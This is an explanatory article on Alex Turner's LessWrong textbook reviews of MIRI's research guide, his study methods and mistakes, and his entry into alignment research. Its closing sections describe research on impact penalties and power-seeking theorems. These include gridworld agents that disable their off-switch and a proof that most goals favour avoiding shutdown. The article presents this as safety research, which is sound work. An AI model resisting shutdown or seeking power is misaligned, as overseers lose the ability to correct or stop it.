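# Alex Turner's "Insights from" textbook posts and MIRI's research guide

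## MIRI's research guide and the posts Turner wrote about it

The "Insights from" posts are a series of textbook reviews that Alex Turner began publishing in February 2018 on LessWrong, a web forum about rationality and artificial intelligence. Turner, who posts there as TurnTrout, was then a PhD student working on computational chemistry, with an undergraduate background in computer science and no mathematics degree. In early 2018 Turner became convinced that somebody had to solve the AI alignment problem, which is how to build AI systems that reliably do what people want, but remembered little of the formal mathematics that seemed necessary. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, had published a list of textbooks and papers for people in roughly this position. Turner started reading the textbooks and wrote a post about each one.

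### What MIRI was working on

MIRI studies how to make smarter-than-human AI safe. The research behind the reading list is called agent foundations, mathematical work on how an ideal reasoning and acting system should behave, done before anyone tries to build one. In *A Guide to MIRI's Research*, Soares compares this work to pure mathematics and contrasts it with software engineering. Engineers in many fields get something working first and develop the theory later. Soares considers that order imprudent for systems that might become superintelligent, and wants a theory of general intelligence first.

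The guide illustrates its decision theory problem with a toy computer program, a small universe containing an agent with three possible actions. Action One leads to a low outcome, Two to a medium outcome and Three to a high one. The agent prefers the high outcome, but its internal table wrongly lists Two as the way to get there, so it outputs Two and ends up with the medium outcome. Anyone reading the code can see that Three was the better choice, but stating this formally is much harder. The agent is a deterministic part of a deterministic program and outputs Two every time, so asking what would have happened if it had output Three means asking about something the program never does. Answering that question requires constructing a counterfactual universe, and Soares writes that no satisfactory theory explains how to do this, even for a reasoner with unlimited computing power and complete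 knowledge of the program.

Soares describes five other topic areas:

- Realistic world-models. The standard mathematical theory of ideal prediction, Solomonoff induction, puts the predictor outside the world it predicts. A real AI system is part of its world, and it also has to find the things it cares about inside its own model of that world.
- Logical uncertainty. Someone may know exactly how a complicated machine works and still lack the time to deduce where the ball will come out. Ordinary probability theory has no room for this kind of ignorance, because it assumes that a reasoner already knows every consequence of what it knows.
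- Vingean reflection. A system that improves itself has to justify confidence in a successor more intelligent than itself, whose exact behaviour it cannot predict.
- Corrigibility. The central puzzle is an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button and has no incentive either to cause the press or to prevent it.
- Value learning. A system trained on pictures of happy people might conclude that people value smiling human-shaped objects, and build tiny animatronic ones.

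The corrigibility section also links to early posts by Stuart Armstrong on AI systems with "reduced impact", a subject close to Turner's later research.

### From course list to research guide

A predecessor of the guide, Helm (2013), *Course recommendations for Friendliness researchers*, listed 22 subjects, with textbooks, online courses and courses at four universities for them. ("Friendly AI" was then the usual term for AI with a reliably good effect on humanity.) Louie Helm, who worked for MIRI, had first thought the problem was one of programming, then decided that it was mostly mathematics. The list was still broad, and included cognitive science, numerical analysis, parallel computing and quantum computing. Helm included quantum computing because the universe runs on quantum physics and someone should know what can be computed efficiently in it. Game theory and deep learning appeared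 only in the closing line, and commenters complained within days that game theory was missing from the list.

Nate Soares, later MIRI's executive director, worked through books from this list in 2013 and reviewed them on LessWrong. His *Book Review* (2013) of Paul Halmos's *Naïve Set Theory* follows the pattern of these reviews. It lists the chapters, describes their contents and makes complaints, then advises readers on whether to learn the subject, whether to use this book for it and which parts to read. Soares liked the book's brevity but found it dated. Halmos wrote it in 1960, before mathematicians had shown that the standard axioms of set theory cannot settle the continuum hypothesis, and he presented the axioms as facts, where Soares would have treated them as tools with drawbacks and alternatives. Soares suggested that MIRI replace the book if anyone could find an equally short modern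 one. MIRI kept it, and Turner began with it more than four years later. A later learner, in *In set theory, everything is a set*, gave Soares's and Turner's example as one reason for starting there.

Soares credited the course list with leading to his research job at MIRI, and then rewrote it. MIRI (2014) announced the new guide on 6 November 2014 as a replacement for Helm's list. Helm had included subjects that seemed useful or somewhat relevant, but Soares wanted only what a reader needed to understand the research then under way. He removed functional programming, algorithms, numerical analysis, quantum computing, parallel computing and machine learning, and added the research papers in a suggested order.

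The guide at first left out the standard textbook on AI, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, and this started an argument on LessWrong. One commenter, who was trying to program a general AI at home, said that every real program simplifies the theory behind it. He argued that a theory of safe AI is useless if those simplifications break its safety assumptions, so theorists have to know what the simplifications are. Soares replied that in 1950 Claude Shannon had described an algorithm that would play perfect chess given enough computing time, without needing any of the period's game-playing tricks. He argued that MIRI was at the same stage, because nobody could yet say formally what "friendly" meant, so nobody had a design to simplify. A second commenter replied that Shannon had at least known the rules of chess, and that theorists who ignored working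 systems might spend years on a framework that practitioners had already found to be flawed. The disagreement was about whether one can pick the right idealisation without looking at real systems. Soares said that knowing modern AI was useful but not required, and offered to add the textbook as an optional tool. The guide now includes AI among its basic subjects.

### What the guide contained

When Turner opened the guide, it had a structure that MIRI has changed little since 2015. It begins with the basics: set theory, computability and logic, probability theory, probabilistic inference, statistics, machine learning and AI. For some books Soares recommends only certain chapters, such as the first 18 on set theory and the first four on computability. The six topic areas follow, each with its papers and some with textbooks, for instance on game theory and provability logic (the logic of what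 formal systems can prove about themselves and each other). The guide then lists "other tools", including linear algebra, topology, category theory and discrete mathematics. These are not necessary for understanding MIRI's research, but Soares expects them to help with new work.

Soares advises readers to make sure of the basics, choose one topic area, study it in depth and then try to contribute, rather than read the whole guide from top to bottom. He also asks them not to "grind away for the sake of grinding away" and to skip what they know, drop topics that bore them and replace textbooks they dislike. People generally joined MIRI's research team either by attending a MIRI workshop, though these were infrequent and small, and getting to know the staff, or by making progress on an open problem independently and posting the result on MIRI's research forum.

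MIRI made few revisions to the guide between 2015 and early 2019. It replaced Daphne Koller and Nir Friedman's *Probabilistic Graphical Models* with a book by Judea Pearl on probabilistic inference, and Kenneth Rosen's *Discrete Mathematics* with *Mathematics for Computer Science* by Eric Lehman and colleagues. The additions included Larry Wasserman's *All of Statistics*, MIRI's 2016 research agenda on machine learning, and a theoretical textbook on machine learning. The agenda was a second line of research, and Soares warns in a September 2016 note that the guide is built around the older line.

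A researcher who joined MIRI in 2015 later explained the general thinking behind the list. The researcher argued that anyone who wants a philosophically solid understanding of something should start with mathematics. Breadth and foundations matter most in a field that has not yet found its basic concepts, and the most useful areas for understanding minds are probably those concerned with knowledge, optimisation and algorithms. The researcher had read almost none of the recommended books, and said that nobody had really updated the list since before 2015, so it lacked newer MIRI research. The researcher also advised against spending two years on the mathematics and then asking MIRI for a job, at least without first discussing the plan with someone there.

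MIRI stopped recommending the guide as a starting point in March 2019, after Turner had published most of the reviews below. In a notice at the top, it directed programmers to workshops on AI risk and to engineering jobs that required no familiarity with the research. It advised others to read "Embedded Agency", a newer introduction to agent foundations, along with a general field guide to alignment research, and to use the old reading list for topics they wanted to pursue further. The notice also quotes the MIRI researcher Scott Garrabrant, who had found the introductory class in every subfield of mathematics helpful and the later classes much less so. In June 2022 MIRI added that it was hiring less and had paused the AI risk workshops. It directed newcomers to other introductions and suggested taking questions to LessWrong or to Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, a separate organisation.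 The guide is still online with these notices.

### The posts

Turner published the first review on 28 February 2018 and collected it with its successors in TurnTrout's *Becoming Stronger*, a LessWrong "sequence", or ordered set of posts, with the subtitle "My journey through the MIRI research guide". These are the textbook posts of 2018 and 2019 in order:

| Post | Textbook | Year | On the guide? |
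| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Set Up for Success | Halmos, *Naïve Set Theory* | 2018 | Yes, basics |
| The Art of the Artificial | Russell and Norvig, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* | 2018 | Yes, basics |
| The First Rung | Axler, *Linear Algebra Done Right* | 2018 | Yes, other tools |
| Confounded No Longer | Wasserman, *All of Statistics* | 2018 | Yes, basics |
| Into the Kiln | Tao, *Analysis I* | 2018 | No |
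| Making a Difference Tempore | Sutton and Barto, *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction* | 2018 | No |
| Turning Up the Heat | Tao, *Analysis II* | 2018 | No |
| And My Axiom! | Boolos, Burgess and Jeffrey, *Computability and Logic* | 2019 | Yes, basics |
| Judgment Day | Bazerman and Moore, *Judgment in Managerial Decision Making* | 2019 | No |

Turner later added reviews of books on topology, differential equations, functional analysis, Euclid's geometry, economics and physiology, along with essays on problem-solving, self-teaching, technology use and the PhD.

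Only five of the nine books come from the guide, so the subtitle exaggerates slightly. The first four do, after which Turner chose books to suit his own needs, more or less as Soares had advised. The selection is also closer to the view of the commenter who wanted theorists to know real AI. Russell and Norvig came second, and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards, came sixth. None of the nine is a textbook from the six topic areas. There is also no post on probability theory, which the guide treats as a prerequisite for all of MIRI's research. Turner's *Turning Up the Heat* (2018) ends by naming E. T. Jaynes's *Probability Theory* as the next book, but the sequence has no review of it. Turner sometimes read much more of a book than the guide recommended. The notes on *Computability and Logic* run to chapter 19, although Soares had asked for only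 four chapters.

Rafael Harth, another LessWrong member, also reviewed *Linear Algebra Done Right*, and the similar title makes his review easy to mistake for one of Turner's posts. It covers the second edition of the book, while Turner used the third.

Most of the posts have the same form. They open with a foreword on the circumstances in which Turner read the book, followed by notes under the chapter headings. Some chapters get a one-line summary in the style of an old novel ("In which random variables are detailed…"), some get several paragraphs on whatever Turner found hard or surprising, and some get nothing. The posts then give a verdict on the textbook, followed by a section called "Forwards" with study tips, plans and reflections on motivation or weak points. Several end with an invitation to study MIRI-relevant mathematics together. Turner explained in the first post that other people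 had already reviewed Halmos thoroughly, so there was little point in restating each chapter. The notes are therefore poor substitutes for the textbooks, and are most useful to somebody stuck at the same place in the same book.

A few of the notes do stand on their own, and the one on Simpson's paradox in the *All of Statistics* post is a good example. The paradox arises when a trend that holds within each of several groups reverses once someone pools the groups. Turner imagines a cinema showing a new film. In the first week two-thirds of the audience are young and buy 1.8 large popcorns each on average, while the older third buy 0.7. The average over everybody is

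(2/3 × 1.8) + (1/3 × 0.7) ≈ 1.43.

The older viewers like the film and tell their friends, so in the second week the audience is half young and half old. Everyone is also slightly hungrier, and each group buys 0.1 more per person. The average is now

(1/2 × 1.9) + (1/2 × 0.8) = 1.35.

Both groups bought more popcorn, yet the overall average fell. The increase within the groups would have raised the average by 0.1 on its own. But a sixth of the audience shifted from the group that buys a lot to the group that buys 1.1 fewer per person, which lowered the average by about 0.18. A concessions manager who tracks only the overall average will conclude that some recent decision put customers off. To avoid this mistake, the manager has to compare young viewers with young viewers and old with old, which statisticians call controlling for a confounder.

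## How Turner worked through a textbook

Turner had no lecturer, deadline or exam for most of these books, so he needed another way to check whether he had learned the material. Over the first few books, he developed a method of attempting things before looking at the answer, then comparing the two.

### Sketches, exercises and hints

Turner began making proof sketches while reading *Naïve Set Theory*. Whenever Halmos started a proof, Turner stopped to make a quick mental outline of how it would go before reading on. Some sketches seemed short and easy but turned out not to be rigorous enough. Turner wanted this feedback because it was hard to judge how much rigour was enough without a mathematics degree.

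With *Linear Algebra Done Right*, exercises became Turner's main work. Turner attempted nearly all of them, skipping only those that seemed to teach nothing new or required calculus Turner had forgotten. If a solid proof came to mind, Turner did not write it down, but still checked it against other people's online solutions, not all of which were correct.

After 10 to 20 minutes without progress, Turner looked for a small hint, then worked out what the failed attempt had missed and what would have been a better place to look. Turner called this backpropagating, after the procedure that trains neural networks by tracing errors back to the parts that caused them, and thought it was more efficient than just reading solutions. Turner relied heavily on hints at first but needed fewer later, even though the problems got harder. Turner knew the material in the first three chapters from college,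 so the early trouble was probably with writing proofs rather than linear algebra.

Turner could not find an answer key for *All of Statistics* and used other checks instead. In idle moments, Turner tried to explain ideas such as variance from first principles without looking anything up, starting from the set of possible outcomes and building up through random variables and expectation. Friends on Facebook helped with the exercises, as did members of a Discord server for MIRIx, a network of independent groups that study MIRI's research. In *Turning Up the Heat*, Turner particularly thanks a LessWrong member called TheMajor for explanations and encouragement. A mathematics graduate student with more than five years' experience as a teaching assistant also occasionally answered Turner's questions on Discord.

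Comments on the posts were another check. In the first post, Turner had described a "family" in set theory as a function from an index set to a Cartesian product. A pure mathematician commented that a family is an element of the product. Suppose the index set is {1, 2}, and the sets are {cat, dog} and {tent, fire}. A family picks one thing from each set, for example cat for 1 and fire for 2. Turner's first definition would instead assign a whole pair, such as (cat, fire), to each index. Turner rewrote the passage more than once, without copying the commenter's words, as a test of comprehension.

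### Three hours on Zorn's lemma

Zorn's lemma is about collections in which some pairs of elements may have no order, such as sets ordered by containment. A chain is a part of the collection in which every pair is ordered. The lemma is that if every chain has an upper bound in the collection, then the collection has a maximal element, one with nothing above it. The intuitive argument is to start at any element and keep moving to a larger one, taking an upper bound after each infinite run of steps. The hard part is showing that this process makes sense and has to stop. Halmos proves the lemma before he introduces the infinite ordinal numbers that would let him count the steps, so he argues indirectly, through a series of auxiliary sets.

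Turner understood the statement and the concepts, read other versions of the proof, and still spent three hours on it without success before leaving for class. On the bus home, Turner resolved to understand it, and did. Turner guessed that the mind had kept working on the proof during the day, and that wanting the answer badly had helped. Turner then posted a detailed outline in new notation, complaining that Halmos's version made the reader keep track of too many variables. Two books later, Turner adopted the rule of looking for a hint after 20 minutes, which would have cut this session short.

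Turner's training as a programmer caused another delay in the same book. Turner spent about an hour trying to work out how a function in set theory looks up its output. Such a function is just a set of ordered pairs, so it does not look anything up. Squaring on {1, 2, 3}, for example, is the set {(1, 1), (2, 4), (3, 9)}. A commenter suggested thinking of functions as "Platonic lookup tables". The confusion returned in the linear algebra book, where the sum of two functions looked to Turner like a programming error. Turner merged the programming and set-theory ideas of a function only after that, and used the commenter's phrase to explain how they fit together.

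### Changes with later books

Turner stopped looking up solutions altogether while working through Tao's *Analysis I*. When half an hour wasn't enough to solve a problem, Turner left it and came back later, much as had happened by accident with Zorn's lemma, and occasionally asked a question on Discord. Turner also began leaving the phone at home and reading in an empty classroom, and suspected that this more than doubled the amount learned per hour.

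Tao includes hints with many exercises. In the second half of *Analysis II*, Turner waited a few minutes before reading them, often solved the problem first, and then used the hint to check the proof. Sometimes a hint mentioned a special case, and Turner would recheck the proof for a mistake but find that it already covered that case. Turner also advised readers who worked from quick outlines to ask whether they could write out every step formally.

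Exercises were less useful in *Reinforcement Learning*. Turner had already taken a course on the subject and found most of them either too easy or too much trouble to program. Turner still checked the mathematics in the text. One convergence proof needs a certain matrix to be positive definite, which for a symmetric matrix means that all its eigenvalues are positive, and Sutton and Barto infer this from its column sums. Turner objected that nonnegative column sums are not enough in general. For instance, the matrix with rows (−2, 5) and (5, −2) has column sums of 3 but eigenvalues of 3 and −7. Turner then worked out that the conclusion was still correct, because the matrix in the proof had other properties that Sutton and Barto had not stated clearly.

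Turner read *Computability and Logic* in two passes, several months apart. On the first pass, the definition of minimisation confused Turner for days. Minimisation finds the smallest number that passes some test by trying 0, 1, 2 and so on. If no number passes, the search never ends, and Turner could not see how an operation with no result for some inputs could count as computable. On the second pass, Turner saw that it counts because the procedure finds the result whenever there is one. Turner had kept most of the understanding but forgotten the details, and felt lost on returning to the later chapters. After going back a couple of chapters, Turner was soon bored by how easy they were.

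### Pace

| Textbook | Exercises | Time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *Naïve Set Theory* | No count given | Just over a week, alongside a heavy course load |
| *Linear Algebra Done Right* | Nearly all of 561, except for a random 15% sample in chapters 8–10 | Four weeks, with interruptions |
| *All of Statistics* | "A good number" | Under two weeks, at a few hours a day |
| *Analysis I* | All | Not given |
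| *Analysis II* | All | Finished about three months after the *Analysis I* post, alongside other work |
| *Computability and Logic* | All in the chapters completed (1–19) | Two passes, several months apart |

Turner was proud of the time taken on *Naïve Set Theory*, though Soares had written in *Book Review* that a reader could easily finish the book in a week. The pace on linear algebra is more striking, because the four weeks it took included a week at a Center for Applied Rationality workshop and a few days on statistics. Turner told a commenter that a set of about 20 exercises took three hours at most, which would imply 84 hours for all 561, and that the real total was somewhat lower. The commenter had already spent 12 to 22 hours on the book and was on the first exercises of chapter 2. Turner estimated that reading the book in the normal way would have taken less than half the time,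 and cited a study by Rohrer and Pashler to support practising to mastery.

Turner found proofs very hard at the start. A little over four months later, in the post on reinforcement learning, Turner reported being able to prove that Monte Carlo integration, which estimates an integral from random points, converges to the ordinary Riemann integral. That proof combines material from the statistics book and *Analysis I*.

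### Checking without a teacher

In the first post, Turner raised the worry that someone studying this way, without teachers, might believe they had learned the research guide rigorously, then discover at a MIRIx workshop that their standard had been too low. One commenter replied that reading more textbooks would teach the right level of rigour. Another thought that being very confident and wrong about one's mathematics would take a lot of self-deception, since exercises give instant feedback. Turner later identified a more specific weakness, which was taking shortcuts out of impatience when proving a result already known to be true. The posts contain enough mistakes to test these opinions.

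#### The quintic

Axler remarks in *Linear Algebra Done Right* that nothing like the quadratic formula exists for polynomial equations of degree five (the quintic) or higher, though longer formulas exist for degrees three and four. Turner called this an "incomputability" result and was so surprised that he drew a comparison with two house cats, oblivious to the true nature of the world around them.

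*Quintic Handout* states the narrower theorem that there is no general formula "using only the basic arithmetic operations and taking roots". A number is incomputable only if no procedure can produce its digits, and the roots of a quintic are easy to compute. Derbyshire (2006), in *Unknown Quantity*, a history of algebra, notes that numerical methods solve any particular quintic as accurately as one likes. For example, x⁵ − x − 1 = 0 has a root that no combination of arithmetic and root signs can express. At x = 1.16 the left side is about −0.06, and at x = 1.17 it is about +0.02, so a root lies between them. Repeatedly halving the interval and keeping the half where the sign changes gives 1.1673… to as many digits as needed.

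A commenter corrected Turner by pointing out that x² = 2 also has no exact solution if only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division are allowed, yet nobody finds the square root of 2 mysterious. *Why is the Quintic Unsolvable?* makes the same comparison for quadratics in general. Allowing square roots solves the quadratic, but allowing roots of every order still does not solve the quintic. Another LessWrong member, daozaich, wrote a post on the point, and Turner added a link to it. After later studying Galois theory, the branch of algebra behind the theorem, Turner returned to the comments to laugh at the old mistake. The passage Turner quoted from Axler already mentioned that computers can find good approximations to the roots.

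#### Bessel's correction

The variance of a random quantity is its average squared distance from the mean. To estimate it from n draws, one can add up the squared distances from the sample mean and divide by n, but the result is too small on average. Bessel's correction is to divide by n − 1 instead. Turner wrote that the estimate falls short because the sample mean is "itself often biased", but the mean of random draws from a population is unbiased, meaning that on average it equals the population mean.

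A small example separates the two ideas. Suppose a draw is +1 or −1 with equal probability, so that the true mean is 0 and the true variance is 1. Two draws have four equally likely outcomes:

| Draws | Sample mean | Sum of squared distances from it | Divided by n = 2 | Divided by n − 1 = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| +1, +1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| +1, −1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| −1, +1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
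| −1, −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

The sample mean averages 0, the true mean, so it is unbiased. Dividing by n still gives only 0.5 on average, while dividing by n − 1 gives the correct 1.

The shortfall arises because the sample mean adapts to the draws. When both are +1 it moves to +1 as well, and the spread seems to vanish. Measured from the true mean, every draw would be at distance 1, and dividing by n would give the right answer each time. In general, with μ for the true mean and m for the sample mean,

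sum of (xᵢ − μ)² = sum of (xᵢ − m)² + n(m − μ)².

If the draws are independent and have true variance σ², the left side averages nσ². The last term averages σ², because the mean of n draws has variance σ²/n. The sum that the estimator uses therefore averages (n − 1)σ², and dividing it by n − 1 gives σ² on average. The missing σ² comes from the sample mean varying between samples.

A reader caught a wrong sign in another proof in the post but did not mention this sentence. In the version on Turner's website, the sample mean is now "unreliable" instead of "biased", which is true but does not explain why the estimate is too low rather than too high. Turner gave a better explanation under a later chapter in the same post and credited it to TheMajor. The last draw is determined by the sample mean and the other draws, so only n − 1 of the distances are free to vary.

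#### Exercise 17.6.3

In the third case, Tao's *Analysis II* asks for a function on an interval that is a strict contraction but whose derivative has absolute value 1 somewhere. Turner said the exercise was wrong and advised readers to skip it.

A commenter asked why, and offered f(x) = x/(1 + x) on the interval from 0 to 1 as a solution. For two different points x and y,

|f(x) − f(y)| = |x − y| / ((1 + x)(1 + y)).

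At least one of the points is above 0, so the denominator is greater than 1 and the function always brings points closer together. Its derivative is 1/(1 + x)², which equals 1 at x = 0.

Turner replied that Tao's definition of a strict contraction requires a single number c below 1 such that |f(x) − f(y)| ≤ c|x − y| for every pair of points. The commenter's function has no such c. It multiplies the distance between 0 and 1 by 0.5, but the distance between 0 and 0.1 by 0.91, and the distance between 0 and 0.01 by 0.99. Turner then gave a proof, credited to TheMajor, that the derivative of a strict contraction can never reach 1. The derivative at x is the limit of (f(y) − f(x))/(y − x) as y approaches x. Each of these ratios has absolute value at most c, so their limit does too.

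Turner and the commenter had different versions of the problem. The commenter cited a list of errata in which the condition was only that |f(x) − f(y)| < |x − y| for distinct points, and Turner agreed that this made the exercise solvable. The commenter described this as a change to the definition of a strict contraction, but Tao had left the definition alone and reworded the exercise. His correction appears in *《陶哲轩实分析》部分勘误*, a Chinese reader's page of corrections to the book that reproduces Tao's list as of November 2012, more than five years before Turner's post. Turner was therefore right about the exercise as first printed, but he could have found the repaired version online, and the post still contains his advice to skip the exercise.

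#### Mistakes that the exercises did not catch

Turner did every exercise in *Analysis I* and still gave the wrong formula for the derivative of an inverse function in the post about it. Turner reasoned that run over rise is one divided by rise over run, and wrote that the derivative of f⁻¹ at x is 1/f′(x). The correct expression is 1/f′(f⁻¹(x)), because the slope of f has to come from the matching point on its graph. If f(x) = x² for positive x, the inverse is the square root, whose slope at 4 is 1/4, but Turner's formula gives 1/8. A reader pointed this out in November 2024, more than six years after the post.

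The proofs that Turner displayed as signs of progress also contain slips. Turner's favourite proof from *Analysis I* shows that a differentiable function has slope zero at a local maximum. It assumes that the function is nowhere higher on the whole interval, although a local maximum only has to be the highest point in its own neighbourhood. Another proof, in *Turning Up the Heat*, requires choosing a whole number N large enough that (1 − δ²)ᴺ × √N is at most ε, where δ is between 0 and 1 and ε may be very small. Turner correctly notes that the first factor shrinks faster than the second grows. With δ = 0.5 and ε = 0.1, for example, N = 13 is enough. But Turner then requires √N itself to be at most ε, which is impossible for any positive whole number when ε is below 1. A teacher would have marked both errors, though the results are true and the proofs are easy to repair.

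These slips count against the commenter's claim that exercises give instant feedback, because an exercise does that only if someone other than the solver checks the proof. Turner had stopped consulting solutions by then, and Tao's page for *Analysis I* stated that the book had no solution guide. A learner can now get every step checked by writing the proofs in Lean, a programming language for mathematical proofs. According to *Formalization of Tao's Analysis I in Lean 4*, one reader's Lean version of the book, Tao has since started his own Lean companion. Lean would have rejected the faulty step about the local maximum, but it would not have caught the remarks about the quintic or Bessel's correction, which Turner made in ordinary prose.

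## How Turner moved into alignment research

At the start of 2018, Turner expected to study for years before doing any research on AI safety. Turner instead began research within weeks, before most of the studying, because of an application for a summer internship.

### The internship and the change of adviser

The internship was at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at UC Berkeley. Stuart Russell, who founded CHAI, co-wrote the AI textbook that Turner reviewed second. CHAI wanted applicants with a strong mathematical background and a research proposal. Turner lacked the background and had not yet read any results in the field. An offer seemed unlikely, but applying looked like a good way to find out what to work on.

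Turner looked for a topic in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues. One of its problems is how to avoid side effects. A robot told to carry a box across a room might knock over a vase on the way, because its objective doesn't include avoiding vases. Turner thought for about twenty minutes and had an idea that became the proposal for "whitelist learning". The agent learns from examples which changes to objects are acceptable, and is penalized for causing any other change. For example, the whitelist might include moving a vase but not shattering it.

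Turner suspected that an idea found so quickly either had already occurred to someone or had an obvious flaw. So Turner tried to refute it, first by argument and then with programming experiments, but the experiments supported it.

Turner gives no exact date for the idea, but says the search for openings began in January. The first textbook took just over a week and its review appeared on 28 February, so the idea probably came before any of the books.

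The question of changing fields came up a little later, apparently during the Center for Applied Rationality workshop that interrupted Turner's reading of the linear algebra book. Turner shared a car with Anna Salamon, one of the center's founders, and mentioned preparing for technical work on AI safety. Salamon asked why, in that case, Turner was working on molecules. About a week later Turner sat down to think the question through, and CHAI accepted Turner's application soon afterwards.

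Turner was in the second year of a PhD, with about four more years of chemistry ahead. The adviser doubted that safety measures for more advanced AI were important and seemed unlikely to support a change of topic. Leaving the lab meant giving up a paid position, and Turner would have no promise of funding after the summer. If no other professor was interested, Turner might have to leave the PhD or go into debt. Turner asked for advice from friends, confidential services at the university, and safety researchers at several universities, MIRI and the Future of Life Institute. Turner also imagined looking back a year later on a disastrous switch and tried to work out what had gone wrong.

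One worry was that most graduate students who disagree with an adviser in this way are probably mistaken. A commenter questioned this, noting that the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton thinks the future depends on some graduate student who deeply distrusts everything Hinton says. Turner's old adviser argued against the move but respected the decision. Prasad Tadepalli, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, became his new adviser, and Turner spent the summer at CHAI under Dylan Hadfield-Menell.

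Turner published an account of this in June 2018, after five of the nine textbook reviews. The proposal, the internship and the new adviser were already in place, so Turner cannot have needed to finish the reading list to enter the field. The studying may still have helped. Turner was well into it when CHAI made its decision, and already had a computer science degree and enough programming skill to test the idea.

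### Attainable utility preservation

Turner later called whitelist learning a flawed but fun first attempt. It measured impact by what happened to objects, and other methods at the time similarly measured changes in the state of the world. After a conversation with a friend, Turner wrote a different kind of equation on a whiteboard in a university library. The idea was that an action has a big impact if it changes how well someone can get what they want. A bomb that destroys a city matters because it ruins people's lives, while the same explosion in an empty desert would matter to almost nobody.

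Turner published the resulting method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), in an online post in September 2018. In *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019), Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli gave it a cleaner form and tested it. They assume that designers will sometimes give an agent the wrong objective and correct it later. The correction is useless if the agent has already broken expensive equipment, so the agent should stay able to pursue the right objective even though nobody has specified it yet.

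The agent has a main reward function R and a set of auxiliary reward functions R₁, R₂ and so on, which stand for other goals. For each auxiliary goal, Qᵢ(s, a) is the most reward, counting later rewards somewhat less, that the agent could still collect for that goal after taking action a in situation s. This is the goal's attainable utility. The agent compares each action with ∅, doing nothing:

Penalty(s, a) = sum over i of |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|.

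It then divides the penalty by the total attainable utility after doing nothing, so that the units of the auxiliary goals do not matter:

Scale(s) = sum over i of Qᵢ(s, ∅),

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s).

The weight λ sets how cautious the agent is.

Suppose that a robot can take a shortcut worth 5 or a longer route worth 4, and treat each route as a single action. There is one auxiliary goal, with an attainable value of 10 if the robot does nothing. The shortcut cuts this to 0 and the longer route cuts it to 9. With λ = 0.5, and leaving out the division by Scale for now, the scores are

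- shortcut: 5 − 0.5 × 10 = 0
- longer route: 4 − 0.5 × 1 = 3.5

and the robot takes the longer route. The full formula divides both penalties by 10, which changes the result:

- shortcut: 5 − 0.5 × 10/10 = 4.5
- longer route: 4 − 0.5 × 1/10 = 3.95

The robot now takes the shortcut unless λ is above about 1.11. The penalty is now a fraction of what the robot could otherwise attain, so λ has to be large enough relative to the main reward. The experiments used a main reward of 1 and a default λ of 0.67. For a main reward of 5, the equivalent λ is 3.35, which gives the shortcut 1.65 and the longer route about 3.67.

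The penalty applies to gains in attainable utility as well as losses, even though nobody minds if an agent becomes better able to pursue the right objective. A penalty on losses alone would not discourage the agent from resisting correction. For example, suppose the agent will be shut down unless it disables its off-switch. Doing nothing would leave it unable to pursue any goal, so disabling the switch raises every attainable utility.

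The comparison with doing nothing also restarts at every step. If the agent were instead compared with a world in which it had never acted, it might save a vase from falling off a conveyor belt, collect the reward for saving it, and then put the vase back to break, so that the world again matched the one without the agent.

Turner and colleagues tested these choices with random auxiliary goals in five gridworlds, tiny simulated environments in which an agent moves from square to square. For comparison, they also tested an ordinary learner with no penalty and an earlier method, Victoria Krakovna and colleagues' relative reachability, which penalises making states of the environment harder to reach.

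| Gridworld | Side effect to avoid | Ordinary learner | Relative reachability | AUP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Options | Pushing a crate into a corner for good | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Damage | Bumping into a person | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Correction | Disabling the off-switch | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Offset | Saving a vase, then putting it back on the belt | Passes | Fails | Passes |
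| Interference | Stopping a pallet on its way to a person | Passes | Passes | Passes |

The AUP agent in the table had a perfect model of its environment and looked nine steps ahead. A simpler version without a model failed Correction because it compared only the next step. An agent that waits one step can still disable the switch on the next, so waiting seems to barely reduce its ability to achieve the auxiliary goals, and disabling the switch immediately incurs only a tiny penalty.

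The most surprising result was that as few as five random goals, none of which referred to crates or people, produced cautious behaviour. Turner and his colleagues took this as a sign that the ability to achieve one goal is tied to the ability to achieve many others. The table is weaker evidence that AUP is better than relative reachability, because they expected relative reachability to pass all five tests too if it also counted gains and restarted the comparison at every step. In 2020 Turner and two colleagues moved from gridworlds to a larger, more chaotic game, where preserving the ability to pursue a single random goal was enough to keep an agent from disturbing fragile patterns.

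### The power-seeking theorems

The off-switch test bears on an older argument, made by writers such as Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom, that intelligent agents with very different goals would tend to stay active and acquire resources, because doing so helps with almost any goal. Critics replied that this attributes human instincts to machines. In 2019 Turner thought the original claim ought to be provable, at least in a small mathematical model.

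Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. For a situation s,

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average over R of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)].

Here V* is the most reward an agent starting in s can collect under the reward function R. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for starting in s, which the agent cannot influence. The factor in front converts the total into an average per step.

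Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in one state forever gets that state's reward, which averages 1/2, so its POWER is 1/2. An agent that can settle either where it is or in one neighbouring state will choose the higher of the two rewards, which averages 2/3.

The main result is about which actions are best for most reward functions. Suppose an agent cares only about its long-run average reward, and can either shut down for good or stay on and settle in state A or state B. If the three final states get the rewards 1, 2 and 3 in some order, shutting down is best in only two of the six possible orders, the ones where the off state gets the 3. With a thousand states to settle in instead of two, shutting down would be best in only one case in 1,001.

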